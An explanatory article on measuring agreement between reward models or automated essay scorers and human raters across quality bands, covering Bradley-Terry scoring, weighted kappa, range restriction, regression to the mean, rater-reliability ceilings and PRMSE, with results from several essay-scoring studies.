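# Where reward models disagree with humans across the range of response quality

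## Reward models, essay-scoring machines and how their agreement with people is measured

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a prediction of how much people would prefer that response. Developers of language models use this score in place of a human judge because training requires far more judgments than people could supply. The scores are useful only to the extent that they agree with people's judgments. Test results usually give that agreement as a single figure, which doesn't show whether it is equally strong for bad, ordinary and very good responses. A reward model could easily tell a very bad answer from a very good one and still be unreliable on the ordinary answers in between.

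Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue, and a language model produces three responses. The poor one says the color is reflected from the sea. The middling one correctly says that sunlight scatters in the air, but gives no further detail. The excellent one explains that air molecules scatter blue light much more strongly than red, and uses this to account for red sunsets. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a five-point scale for rating responses, on which 1 is very poor, 3 is okay and 5 is excellent. A person using it might give these three a 1, a 3 and a 5. Suppose a reward model scores them −2.0, 1.5 and 2.0 (invented numbers). It ranks the responses in the same order as the person, but scores the middling one almost as high as the excellent one. Whether that counts as a disagreement with the person depends on what the scores mean.

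### From pairwise choices to a score

A reward model starts out as an ordinary language model. Developers attach a small output layer that returns a single number instead of the next word, and then they need examples of human judgment. The usual kind is a pair: a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. To connect scores with picks, most developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

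P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Training adjusts the model's weights to maximize the probability of the choices people made, by minimizing the sum of −log P over all the pairs. A pair with the preferred response 3.5 points ahead adds about 0.03 to the sum, a pair with it 0.5 ahead adds 0.47, and a pair with it 0.5 behind adds 0.97. Most of the adjustment therefore comes from pairs whose scores are close or in the wrong order.

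For the question about the sky, the formula predicts from the gap of 3.5 between the middling and poor responses that 97 people in 100 would choose the middling one. From the gap of 0.5 between the excellent and middling responses, it predicts that only 62 in 100 would choose the excellent one. If nearly everyone would choose the excellent one, the reward model is badly wrong about that pair, even though it ranks the two responses correctly.

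The formula does not fix the scale's zero point. As Lambert points out, adding 10 to every score changes none of the probabilities. A statistical treatment with the same title as his book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), presents this as the identification result that pairwise choices can identify only differences in reward. So a score of 1.5 does not mean "middling", and the response that a person picked may only have been the less bad of two. Measuring how a reward model does on middling responses requires quality bands (low, middle, high) from another source, ideally people who rate each response separately.

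Some developers skip the pairs and train the model to predict such ratings directly. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on the same prompts and responses. Annotators rated two responses to each prompt on a five-point helpfulness scale, then chose the one they preferred. Their preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference in ratings. But when the two ratings were equal, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, so a five-point scale misses distinctions that people can make side by side. On RewardBench, a public test, the reward model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, close to the 91.5 to 92.7 scored by those trained from scratch on pairs.

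Developers then use the reward model to train the policy, the language model they want to improve. The policy generates responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. A penalty limits how far the policy drifts from a frozen copy of the starting model. No person scores responses during this process, so errors in the reward model's scores directly affect the policy.

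### The two kinds of exam scoring

Testing organizations faced a similar substitution of machine scoring for human scoring much earlier. *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (Zhang, 2013) describes how human scoring works at ETS, which produces the GRE and the TOEFL. Raters follow a rubric, a written account of what an essay must have to earn each score. ETS has to recruit raters, teach them the rubric, certify them and keep monitoring them. In 2012, more than 655,000 people took the GRE and wrote over 1.3 million essays.

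Automated essay scoring replaces some or all human reading of essays with a model that returns one overall score, often on a scale such as 1 to 6. Page built one of the earliest systems in the 1960s. *Automated Essay Scoring Using Transformer Models* (Ludwig, Mayer and colleagues, 2021) reports that four people rated 276 school essays, and a regression then predicted their ratings from countable features such as length and punctuation, with a multiple correlation of 0.71. Later systems use neural networks instead of hand-picked features, but the procedure has hardly changed. ETS's *Using AI for faster and better scoring* (2024) says that people score a set of responses, then developers train an algorithm to replicate those scores and validate it before use. Since January 2026, an engine of this kind has scored the writing and speaking sections of the TOEFL, which reports results from 1 to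 6 in half-point steps. ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2026) still calls human rating a critical component because the engine is trained on it.

Short-answer scoring, the other branch, uses a rubric that awards points for specified content. A question might ask for two things a plant needs for photosynthesis, at one point each. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis, pooled 890 results from studies in which language models scored children's short answers to ten questions of this general type. A short answer with half marks contains one required item and lacks another, whereas an essay with a middle score may be mediocre throughout, or good in one respect and weak in another. Responses from a language model can be middling in either way, and whether essays or short answers make the better comparison depends on the prompt.

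Both branches, like reward modeling, use human judgments as the training target and then as the test. Zhang warns that a scorer built this way can inherit the raters' errors, and that agreement with raters is not enough to justify its use. One error Zhang lists is scale shrinkage, the tendency to avoid extreme scores. Raters with this tendency give middle scores to essays that belong at the ends of the scale, and a scorer that copies them faithfully will do the same.

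The analogy has limits. An essay scorer has to match a specific number, so if it scores every essay a point too high, every score is wrong. The same shift in a reward model leaves its ranking of responses unchanged. Exam raters are also certified, while reward-model data often come from crowdworkers supplied by a data vendor or from ordinary users who click on the answer they prefer. Finally, an essay stays the same after it is scored, but training changes the policy in response to the reward model's scores. After some training, the policy produces responses unlike those used to check the reward model, so the original agreement figure may no longer apply to them.

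### Exact agreement, weighted kappa and ranking accuracy

Exact agreement is the share of responses to which two scorers give the same score. If a rater gives five essays 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, and a machine gives them 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5, exact agreement is 80%. The statistic is easy to understand, but a machine can do well on it without judging the essays. If raters give 80% of essays a 3, a machine that gives every essay a 3 also reaches 80%. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) treats exact agreement as a secondary measure because uneven score distributions can skew it.

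The standard measure in essay scoring is quadratic weighted kappa. It squares each difference between the two scores, adds them up, and compares the total with what chance would produce if the machine's scores were dealt out at random among the essays:

kappa = 1 − (observed squared differences) / (squared differences expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the machine that always prints 3. For the five essays above, the observed total is 1 and the chance total is 10.6, so kappa is 0.91. If the machine had given the third essay a 5 instead of a 4, exact agreement would still be 80%, but kappa would fall to 0.69, because a miss by two points counts four times as much as a miss by one.

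Neither statistic suits a reward model trained on pairs, because its scores have no fixed scale. Such models are usually measured by ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model scores the human-preferred response higher. In the sky example, the invented model orders all three pairs correctly, for 100%. If it had scored the middling response 2.3, it would have ordered only two correctly. Guessing gives 50%. *DualEval* (2026) reports ranking accuracy for two reward models on pairs where users had picked a winner. This excludes ties, the pairs people found hardest to tell apart. A public model agreed with the users on 57% of coding pairs and 71% of math pairs, and a proprietary one on 74% and 88%.

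Such filtering is common, and it directly affects the middle of the scale if close calls are concentrated there. Wang and colleagues gave each pair to three to five annotators, whose raw choices agreed with a kappa of only 0.489. They then excluded outlying annotations, dropped the 10% of pairs with the widest remaining disagreement, and dropped another 22% whose average preference was zero. Kappa rose to 0.878. This makes sense for training, since a model learns little from contradictory labels. But testing a reward model on the remaining pairs leaves out the ones that divided people.

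All these figures should be compared with how well people agree with each other. On ASAP, a widely used collection of essays on eight prompts, *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) reports an average kappa of 0.754 between two human raters and 0.817 for a strong automated scorer, though the two figures use slightly different target scores. For pairwise choices, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that fresh human labels matched the original human ones 81% of the time on objective questions and 76% on subjective ones. A reward model with 75% accuracy on the subjective questions would therefore match the original labels about as often as another person would.

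### A good overall figure with a weak middle

In a hypothetical set of thirty essays, a human rater scores ten as 1, ten as 2 and ten as 3. The machine gives the same score as the rater to every 1 and every 3, but does little better than guessing on the 2s.

| Human score | Machine gives 1 | Machine gives 2 | Machine gives 3 | Exact agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (low) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
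| 2 (middle) | 3 | 4 | 3 | 40% |
| 3 (high) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 100% |

Overall exact agreement is 80% and quadratic weighted kappa is 0.87. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) follows a convention under which a kappa of 0.80 or more is "almost perfect", but it also cautions that kappa is sensitive to the distribution of scores. If the machine behaved exactly the same at each level, but twenty of the thirty essays were middling and five fell at each end, exact agreement would drop to 60% and kappa to 0.63. Both figures would fall because the new set has fewer of the essays the machine can score, even though the machine is no worse.

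The remedy is band-conditional agreement, computed separately within each quality band, as in the last column of the table. Published results for reward models more often break scores down by type of task, and those breakdowns show how uneven the scores behind an average can be. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gets 25%. One of the best models, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, averaged 76.7%, but scored 95.8% on safety and 37.2% on following precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter. The benchmark's correct answers came mostly from checking programs, model judges (general language models prompted to assess responses) and manual verification, so it measures correctness more than human preference.

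*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) offers more relevant evidence and compares reward-model scores with human ratings, using 25 ratings for each example. The scores correlated noticeably less well with the average human rating on responses of similar quality than on the full set. This result is suggestive, but responses can be similar in quality at any level, including excellent. Looking only at similar responses also tends to lower a correlation by itself, an effect called range restriction.

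### Three questions about the middle

The pattern to look for is mid-range degradation, meaning lower agreement in the middle quality bands than at either end. A steady decline in agreement from poor responses to excellent ones would be a different finding, as would low agreement only in the top bands.

The scorer may not be the cause of the fall in agreement on middling essays, although it appears to be in the table. If a second human rater also matched the first on only four of the ten middling essays, the machine would be doing as well as a person. The problem would then lie in the scale, the rubric or the essays, and a better reward model would not fix it.

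If a reward model agrees poorly with people on middling responses, this matters little for a policy whose responses are nearly all excellent already, but a good deal for one that starts out middling. The kind of error matters too. Random errors that cancel out over many responses are less of a worry than a consistent bias toward a feature that is easy to produce. In the sky example, the policy gains 3.5 points by moving from the wrong answer to the thin one, and only another 0.5 by moving from the thin answer to the full one, so training would push it strongly to become adequate but very little to become good.

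## Statistical reasons why agreement varies by quality band

A scorer that is equally accurate on every response can still agree with humans more in some quality bands than in others. Small gaps between responses and range restriction tend to lower agreement in the middle, while regression to the mean lowers it at the ends. The limits of the scale, and the choice of which score defines the bands, can either raise or lower agreement.

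### Small gaps between responses

A perfect reward model, whose scores are exactly the ones that determine people's choices in the Bradley–Terry formula, would always rank the better response higher. People would still sometimes pick the worse one, and would do so more often when the two scores are close. One person would agree with the model 95% of the time when the scores differ by 3 points, 73% when they differ by 1, and 55% when they differ by 0.2. Two people would agree with each other less often, because either may pick the worse response. At a gap of 1, both would pick the better response 53.4% of the time and both would pick the worse one 7.2% of the time, so they would agree on about 61% of such pairs.

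Researchers build this kind of noise into simulated preference data. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), halving the quality gap cuts the share of correct labels from 90% to 75%. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry formula, and 33.6% differed from their noiseless versions. A reward model that ranked every pair correctly would therefore have matched 66.4% of the labels.

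Agreement is lowest for middling responses because there are many responses of similar quality both above and below them. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one reward point, and an evaluator pairs responses at random. A response of average quality is 0.8 points from its partner on average, and a response two standard deviations above or below the mean is 2.0 points away. People would agree with the perfect reward model on 67% of the pairs that contain the average response and 85% of those that contain the extreme one. This looks just like mid-range degradation, although the model has made no mistakes. If the evaluator pairs responses only within equally wide quality bands, the gaps are about the same in every band and the dip in agreement mostly disappears.

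The percentages depend on how well people perceive a gap. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) multiplies the gap by a constant, β, before applying the formula. Labels are random when β is 0 and approach perfect accuracy as it grows. At a gap of 1, raising β from 1 to 2 increases the percentage from 73% to 88%. But β may vary with response quality. If people find middling responses harder to compare even when the gap is the same, agreement will dip there because of the responses, not the reward model.

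### Range restriction

A correlation measures how much two sets of scores vary together, relative to how much they vary in total. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and a machine's scores equal true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.6. Over the full range, the correlation between the machine's scores and true quality is

1 / √(1² + 0.6²) = 0.86.

Inside a band where true quality has a standard deviation of 0.3, roughly what a band one standard deviation wide contains, it is

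0.3 / √(0.3² + 0.6²) = 0.45.

An automated scorer can make equally large errors on two sets of responses and still correlate better with human scores on the set whose quality varies more. Yannakoudakis and Cummins (2015), in *Evaluating the performance of Automated Text Scoring systems*, warn that a correlation rises with the variability of the data because of how the formula works, whatever the true relationship between the scores. This can make a scorer look better than it is. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that when search engines are evaluated, adding systems of widely varying quality to the test raises the correlation between model judges and people, even if the judges cannot tell the best systems apart.

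Range restriction lowers the correlation in every band. It does not create a dip in the middle if the bands are equally wide, but it can if they contain equal numbers of responses. If an evaluator splits a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 into thirds, the middle third is narrower, with a standard deviation of 0.25, compared with 0.53 for each outer third. The machine described above would then have a correlation of 0.38 in the middle third and 0.66 in each of the others.

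Bands of unequal width have misled researchers. In 2019 Peyrard concluded that automatic metrics for judging summaries disagree strongly about high-scoring summaries. *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that this analysis compared a narrow top range with a much wider one. The paper divided each document's score range into three equally wide parts and compared the metrics' rankings within each. Two of the metrics were ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, and BERTScore, which compares words using a language model's internal representations. On one dataset the rank correlation between these two was 0.66 over the whole range, but 0.24 in the low part, 0.38 in the middle and 0.33 at the top. Across all the metrics, agreement showed no clear trend from low to high. The experiment shows on real data that correlation can fall when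 the score range is narrowed, but it used no human scores, so it doesn't show where metrics and people disagree.

### Regression to the mean

Many scorers learn by minimizing the squared difference between their predictions and human scores. When the available features explain only part of the variation in human scores, this error is smallest if predictions stay closer to the average than the human scores do. The scorers then rate weak responses too high and strong ones too low.

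Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, derive the size of this bias for ordinary linear regression. Among responses with a human score of y, the average error is

(R² − 1) × (y − mean),

where R² is the share of variance that the predictor explains. With an R² of 0.7, a response two standard deviations above the mean receives a prediction 0.6 standard deviations too low on average. A response at the mean has no average error.

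Sorting scores into bands turns this bias into a difference in exact agreement. Suppose human scores follow a bell curve and the evaluator cuts both the human scores and the predictions into bands one standard deviation wide. For a response at the center of the middle band, the prediction lands in the same band 72.5% of the time. For one at the center of the band two standard deviations higher, it does so 40.5% of the time. Averages over each band are lower, at about 68% and 33%. Agreement is therefore highest in the middle band, which is the opposite of mid-range degradation. The TOEFL essay results in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) also show the highest accuracy in the medium band.

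Much of the drop comes from how the predictions are spread out, and not from how much the scorer can tell about a response. Lee and Chen propose a regression that forces the average prediction to match the outcome at every level. In this example, their method amounts to dividing each prediction's distance from the mean by 0.7. The stretched predictions put the responses in exactly the same order, but exact agreement at the band centers becomes flat:

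| Predictions | Score that defines the bands | Center of middle band | One standard deviation up | Two standard deviations up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Human | 72.5% | 63% | 40.5% |
| Stretched | Human | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Original | Machine | 64% | 64% | 64% |

Stretching the predicted scores makes them less accurate in the middle of the quality range and raises the overall squared error. It doesn't change ranking accuracy, which depends only on order. An essay scorer evaluated by exact agreement can therefore look most accurate in the middle, while a reward model with the same kind of information looks least accurate there when evaluated on pairs.

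### Scale ends and the score that defines the bands

On a scale from 1 to 6, a rater can score an essay that deserves a 3 too high or too low, but can only score one that deserves a 6 too low. Suppose a rater's impression equals the deserved score plus an error with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the rater rounds it to the nearest score on the scale. An essay that deserves a 3 then gets the right score about 60% of the time, and one that deserves a 6 gets it 80% of the time, because any error upward still ends in a 6. Two such raters agree on 43% of the essays that deserve a 3 and 67% of those that deserve a 6.

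Exact agreement is therefore higher at the ends of the scale than in the middle, but so is average error. Errors on the middling essay cancel out, while errors on the top essay can only lower its score, which averages 5.79. A stronger bias can outweigh the ends' advantage in exact agreement. For example, in *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026), language models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that humans scored 6 and 2.15 to essays that humans scored 1.

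The last row of the table above shows that the measured error also depends on whether responses are sorted by human score or by prediction. The original predictions are too low for responses with high human scores, but when responses are grouped by prediction, the average error is zero at every level. An astronomy paper, *Predicting the global far-infrared SED of galaxies via machine learning techniques* (2019), describes the same pattern in a neural network. The network overestimated the smallest true values and underestimated the largest, but its predictions were unbiased at each predicted value. Stretching the predictions introduces bias when responses are grouped by prediction. For the stretched scorer, responses with a prediction two standard deviations above the mean have human scores that are, on average, only 1.4 standard deviations above it.

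Sorting responses by the average of the human and machine scores can by itself create a dip in agreement in the middle of the quality range. On a five-point scale, an average of 5 is possible only if both scorers gave a 5, so agreement in the top band is always perfect. An average of 3 can come from 3 and 3, from 2 and 4, or from 1 and 5. If two scorers picked numbers from 1 to 5 at random, they would agree on 100% of the responses at each end and 20% of those with an average of 3.

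Sorting by one human score avoids that problem but creates another. The responses that one rater scored very high include some that are excellent and some that the rater overrated. Suppose again that true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and rater error has a standard deviation of 0.6, but the scale now has no upper or lower limit. Responses that the rater placed 2 points above the mean then average only 1.47 in true quality. A model that measured true quality perfectly would appear to underrate this group by 0.53. A second human who rated the same responses without seeing the first score would also give them 1.47 on average. Rater error also puts some responses in the wrong bands, which blurs any real difference between the middle and the ends.

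### Scoring a second human on the same bands

An evaluator can detect much of this by running the same analysis on a second person's ratings, with the same responses, bands and statistic, and checking whether agreement dips in the same bands. Preferably, different raters should define the bands and supply the reference scores. With three independent ratings per response, one can sort the responses into bands, another can serve as the reference, and the third can be compared with that reference in the same way as the reward model's score.

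Collecting more ratings per response makes it easier to sort responses into the right quality band. If four people rate each response instead of one, the error of the average rating falls from 0.6 to 0.3. Responses with an average rating 2 points above the mean then have a true quality that is, on average, 1.83 points above the mean instead of 1.47.

Comparing the machine with a second human still requires care when people disagree a lot. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a language model label a dataset in which five people had already labeled whether one sentence follows from another. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. Over the whole dataset, alpha was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between their majority label and the model's, so the model looked as good as a person. The figures were 0.04 and 0.37 on the items where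 people disagreed most, and 1.00 and 0.83 on the 58% of items where all five agreed.

Elangovan and colleagues conclude that noisy labels create an illusion of human-level performance, and they recommend reporting results separately for items with different amounts of human disagreement. The advice is sound, but the comparison on unanimous items is less fair to the model than it looks. Human agreement on those items is 1.00 because they were selected for unanimity, and a sixth person would probably not match all of them either. Comparing the model with a new human label would be fairer.

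Another approach is to check whether a machine's score lies between those of two human graders. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports how often this happens and how far the remaining scores fall outside the human range. This avoids treating one grader's score as the truth, but the range is wider where the graders disagree more. If they disagree more about middling essays, the machine's scores for those essays will more easily count as acceptable.

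### Ceilings from rater reliability

Human-human agreement is a useful yardstick but not an upper limit. Uto derives two higher limits for quadratic weighted kappa from classical test theory, which treats each rating as a true score plus random error. A response's true score is the average it would receive from an unlimited number of raters. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores:

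reliability = true-score variance / (true-score variance + error variance)

A machine that predicted every true score would reach a kappa of about the square root of the reference scores' reliability, which Uto calls the theoretical ceiling. A machine with as much error as one human rater would reach the human-like ceiling, which is the square root of the product of one rater's reliability and the reference scores' reliability. When the reference is the average of two ratings, both ceilings are normally higher than human-human kappa, because averaging removes some of the noise.

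Simulations with known true scores support the formula. With the noisiest raters that Uto tried, an ideal machine reached a kappa of 0.797, close to the predicted ceiling of 0.806, while human-human kappa was only 0.482. On the ASAP essays, the human-like ceiling averages 0.805 and the theoretical ceiling 0.926. The strong scorer, with a kappa of 0.817, therefore roughly matches a single rater but is still well below the theoretical ceiling. The two ceilings are further apart on ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners with separate scores for six traits. The human-like ceiling there is 0.577 and the theoretical ceiling 0.816. Human-human kappa averages 0.501, and a recent scorer reached 0.685.

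Uto computes these ceilings for whole datasets. Inside a quality band they are much lower, because true scores vary less there while the raters' error stays the same. With a rater error of 0.6 and a two-rater average as the reference, the formulas give:

| Responses | Human-human kappa | Human-like ceiling | Theoretical ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full range, true standard deviation 1 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
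| One band, true standard deviation 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

A kappa of 0.50 would be poor for the full range, but inside this band it would be close to the best possible.

The same reasoning applies to pairs. If two people with independent errors agree on 76% of pairs, as in the relabeling of subjective questions in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a perfect reward model would agree with either person on 76% to 86% of them. The figure is 86% if all the pairs are equally difficult, and 76% if some are obvious and people choose at random on the rest.

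These ceilings assume that raters' errors are independent and equally large for all responses. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that raters share, such as a liking for long essays, and Uto notes that the real ceiling may be lower in that case. Uto also leaves strong floor and ceiling effects for future work, which matters when the ceilings are applied to separate quality bands because these effects are concentrated in the lowest and highest bands.

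### Measuring machines against true scores

Researchers at ETS have worked on a measure that corrects for rater noise directly. The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) is the share of the variance in true scores that the machine's scores explain:

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error against true scores) / (variance of true scores)

Nobody can observe true scores, but two ratings per response are enough to estimate their variance and the machine's mean squared error against them. RSMTool's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation for ETS's evaluation software, describes the method. Half the average squared difference between the two ratings estimates the error variance of a single rater. Averaging two ratings halves that variance, so the evaluator subtracts half of it from both the machine's mean squared error against the average rating and the variance of the average ratings.

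For example, suppose one rater's error variance is 0.36, the average of two raters' scores has a variance of 1.18, and the machine's mean squared error against that average is 0.38. Averaging two ratings halves the error variance to 0.18. Subtracting 0.18 from the variance and the mean squared error leaves 1.00 and 0.20, for a PRMSE of 1 − 0.20/1.00 = 0.80. Without the correction, the machine would appear to explain only 68% of the variance.

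*Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* (Loukina, Madnani and colleagues, 2020) tested PRMSE on 10,000 simulated responses with known true scores and 200 simulated raters of varying reliability. One machine's scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the average rating from pairs of noisy raters and 0.86 with the average from pairs of reliable ones, though the machine's scores were identical. Subtracting the machine's correlation from the human-human correlation did not remove the effect of rater noise, as the result ranged from −0.05 to −0.30. PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, close to the known value of 0.80. An evaluator who relies only on this subtraction in each quality band could therefore still mistake a difference in rater noise for a difference in the machine's accuracy.

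*Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) applies PRMSE to generative AI graders and uses the PRMSE of a second human rater as the benchmark. PRMSE has no agreed passing mark, and it can conflict with older statistics such as kappa. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, mention one test item with a PRMSE of 0.25 but a kappa of 0.86.

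PRMSE needs two changes before it can show whether a machine is worse on middling responses. The evaluator has to estimate rater error separately in each quality band, using ratings that weren't used to define the bands. Loukina and colleagues assume that rater error does not depend on a response's true score, but it may. If raters are noisier in the middle, subtracting one error estimate for the whole dataset removes too little there, and the remaining rater error is counted as the machine's.

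The other change is to the denominator. PRMSE corrects for noise but not for range restriction. In a band where true scores have a variance of 0.09, the machine from the example, with its error of 0.20, would have a PRMSE of −1.2, although it is as accurate as before. The corrected squared error is 0.20 in both cases, so it is the better figure to compare across bands. A reward model's scores have no fixed scale, so the evaluator would first have to fit one conversion from rewards to human ratings and use it for every band.

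Estimating rater error within each quality band takes many human ratings. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 responses with two ratings each, or perhaps 500 if the raters' scores correlate above 0.65. With 100 responses and noisy raters, some of their PRMSE estimates were around 1.6, though a true share of variance cannot exceed 1. A study with five bands might need several thousand responses with at least three ratings each, one to assign the response to a band and two to estimate rater error.

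## Essay scoring: agreement by score band

Automated scorers often agree with human raters most on middling essays and least at one or both ends of the scale, which is the reverse of mid-range degradation. But many scorers give middling scores more often than raters do, so they match raters on some middling essays regardless of how well they judge quality. In one large recent study, correcting for this tendency removes almost all of the difference in agreement between middling essays and the rest.

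That study, *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, tested Gemma-3-27B-it, a Google language model with downloadable weights, on 12,100 TOEFL essays in July 2026. The study's author had earlier fine-tuned the model on 480 essays about two other topics. At least two trained ETS raters had scored each test essay from 1 to 5. ETS combined their scores and published only the resulting band: low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) or high (4 to 5). The study sorted the model's scores into the same bands.

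| Band from human raters | Essays | Model: low | Model: medium | Model: high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 1,330 | 57.6% | 42.3% | 0.2% |
| Medium | 6,568 | 4.1% | 84.9% | 11.0% |
| High | 4,202 | 0.0% | 27.0% | 73.0% |

On all eight essay topics, the model did best on medium-scoring essays and worst on low-scoring ones. It placed only two essays at the opposite end of the scale from the raters. Both break off mid-sentence in the published collection, so the raters and the model may have read different texts.

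The model put 60.1% of all the essays in the medium band, while the raters put 54.3% there. A scorer that handed out bands at random in the model's proportions would get 60.1% of the medium essays right, 31.3% of the high ones and only 8.5% of the low ones. The model's gain over such a scorer, as a share of the largest gain possible, is

gain = (share correct − share correct by chance) / (1 − share correct by chance).

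For medium essays, the gain is (0.849 − 0.601) / (1 − 0.601), or 0.62. It is 0.61 for high essays and 0.54 for low ones. The medium band's lead of 12 percentage points over the high band therefore comes almost entirely from how often the model used each band. The low band still trails, and with 1,330 essays the gap is too large to be sampling error.

When the essays are sorted by the model's band instead of the raters' band, agreement is no longer highest in the medium band. The raters agreed with 74% of the model's low placements, 77% of its medium ones and 81% of its high ones.

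The table also shows how this scorer would do on pairs, the usual test for reward models. Given two essays drawn at random from different human bands, the model's bands would rank a high essay above a low one 88% of the time and tie them the other 12%. They would rank a high essay above a medium one 66% of the time, and a medium essay above a low one 60% of the time. Nearly all the remaining high-medium and medium-low pairs would be ties, but the model's half-point scores could break many of them. Pairs that include a medium essay look hardest here because a medium essay is never more than one band away from its partner.

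The band that the model scores most accurately also depends on the writers' language background. For German speakers, the model placed 63.6% of medium essays and 85.6% of high essays correctly. For Japanese speakers, the figures were 91.9% and 51.6%. Within each band, writers from European-language backgrounds received scores 0.21 to 0.33 points higher on average than writers from East Asian ones. A difference of that size moves essays across the band boundaries and can change which band looks easiest. The difference may be a bias, but the bands are wide, so the German speakers' medium essays may have been better than the Japanese speakers'. The public collection doesn't include the individual raters' scores, so it can't be used to check whether human-human agreement varies in the same way.

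### French exams, American school essays and British coursework

The TOEFL collection has five times as many medium essays as low ones. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues, 2026) used a more balanced set of 27,683 essays from a French certification test. The test has six levels, from A1 for beginners to C2 for mastery. At least two people rated each essay, and the reference level combined their ratings with the candidate's overall result.

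The study reports an F1 score for each level. F1 combines recall, the share of a level's essays that the scorer identifies, with precision, the share of essays the scorer places at that level that belong there. Overusing a level lowers precision, so F1 rewards guessing a middle level less than plain accuracy does.

| Scorer | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | C1 | C2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
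| Language model alone, main set | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Best scorer, main set | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Human raters, main set | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Best scorer, second set | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

On the main set, agreement was no higher at the middle levels. A French language model used alone did worst at B2, just above the middle. The best scorer, which combined that model's output with measured features of the writing, did worst at C2 and placed 56% of the C2 essays in C1. The human raters did about equally well at every level, but their ratings had helped to set the reference levels. This inflates their figures and makes them a poor baseline for judging the automated scorers.

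The second set had only 961 essays, but 9 to 55 people rated each one. Against these more reliable ratings, the best scorer did best at the middle levels and worst at the two lowest. Wilkens and colleagues suggest that inconsistent human ratings had made C2 look harder to score than it was. That may be right, but the second set also followed the exam's real mix of levels. F1 tends to be higher at common levels even if the scorer is no better at telling them apart, so the change in mix could explain some of the improvement at the middle levels.

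The rules for combining several judgments also affect which band has the lowest agreement. *Specialists or Generalists?* (Idowu and Almasoud, 2026) compared two ways of using GPT-5.1 to grade 450 essays by American secondary students. A single-agent grader gave each essay a score from 1 to 6. A multi-agent grader ran the model separately on content, structure and language, then ran it a fourth time to combine the three reports. If any of the three gave a 1, the final score had to be 1, and a 2 from any of them capped the final score at 2 or 3. In the versions below, both graders also saw two sample essays for each score.

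| Human score | Essays | Single-agent, exact agreement | Multi-agent, exact agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| 2 | 120 | 55.0% | 65.8% |
| 3 | 168 | 54.2% | 52.4% |
| 4 | 103 | 61.2% | 57.3% |
| 5 | 26 | 30.8% | 30.8% |
| 6 | 3 | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The single-agent grader did best on essays scored 4 and worse toward both ends. The multi-agent grader did best on the weakest essays and much worse on strong ones. A rule that produces more 1s will catch more of the essays that deserve a 1 even if it assigns them indiscriminately, so the 73.3% needs the same correction for chance as the TOEFL figures. But the rule did more than add 1s indiscriminately, because the multi-agent grader got 14 more essays right overall: 21 more among the 1s and 2s, and 7 fewer among the 3s and 4s.

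Neither grader matched the human score on more than 8 of the 26 essays scored 5. With so few essays, the true agreement rate could be from about 15% to 50%, but even the top of that range is below the rates for essays scored 4. Only three essays were scored 6, which is too few to draw a conclusion.

The size of the errors shows compression toward the middle most clearly. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. They kept 608 for the final test and compared the models' marks with the official ones on a scale from 0 to 100.

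| Official mark | Average machine error, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above (First class) | −11.9 |

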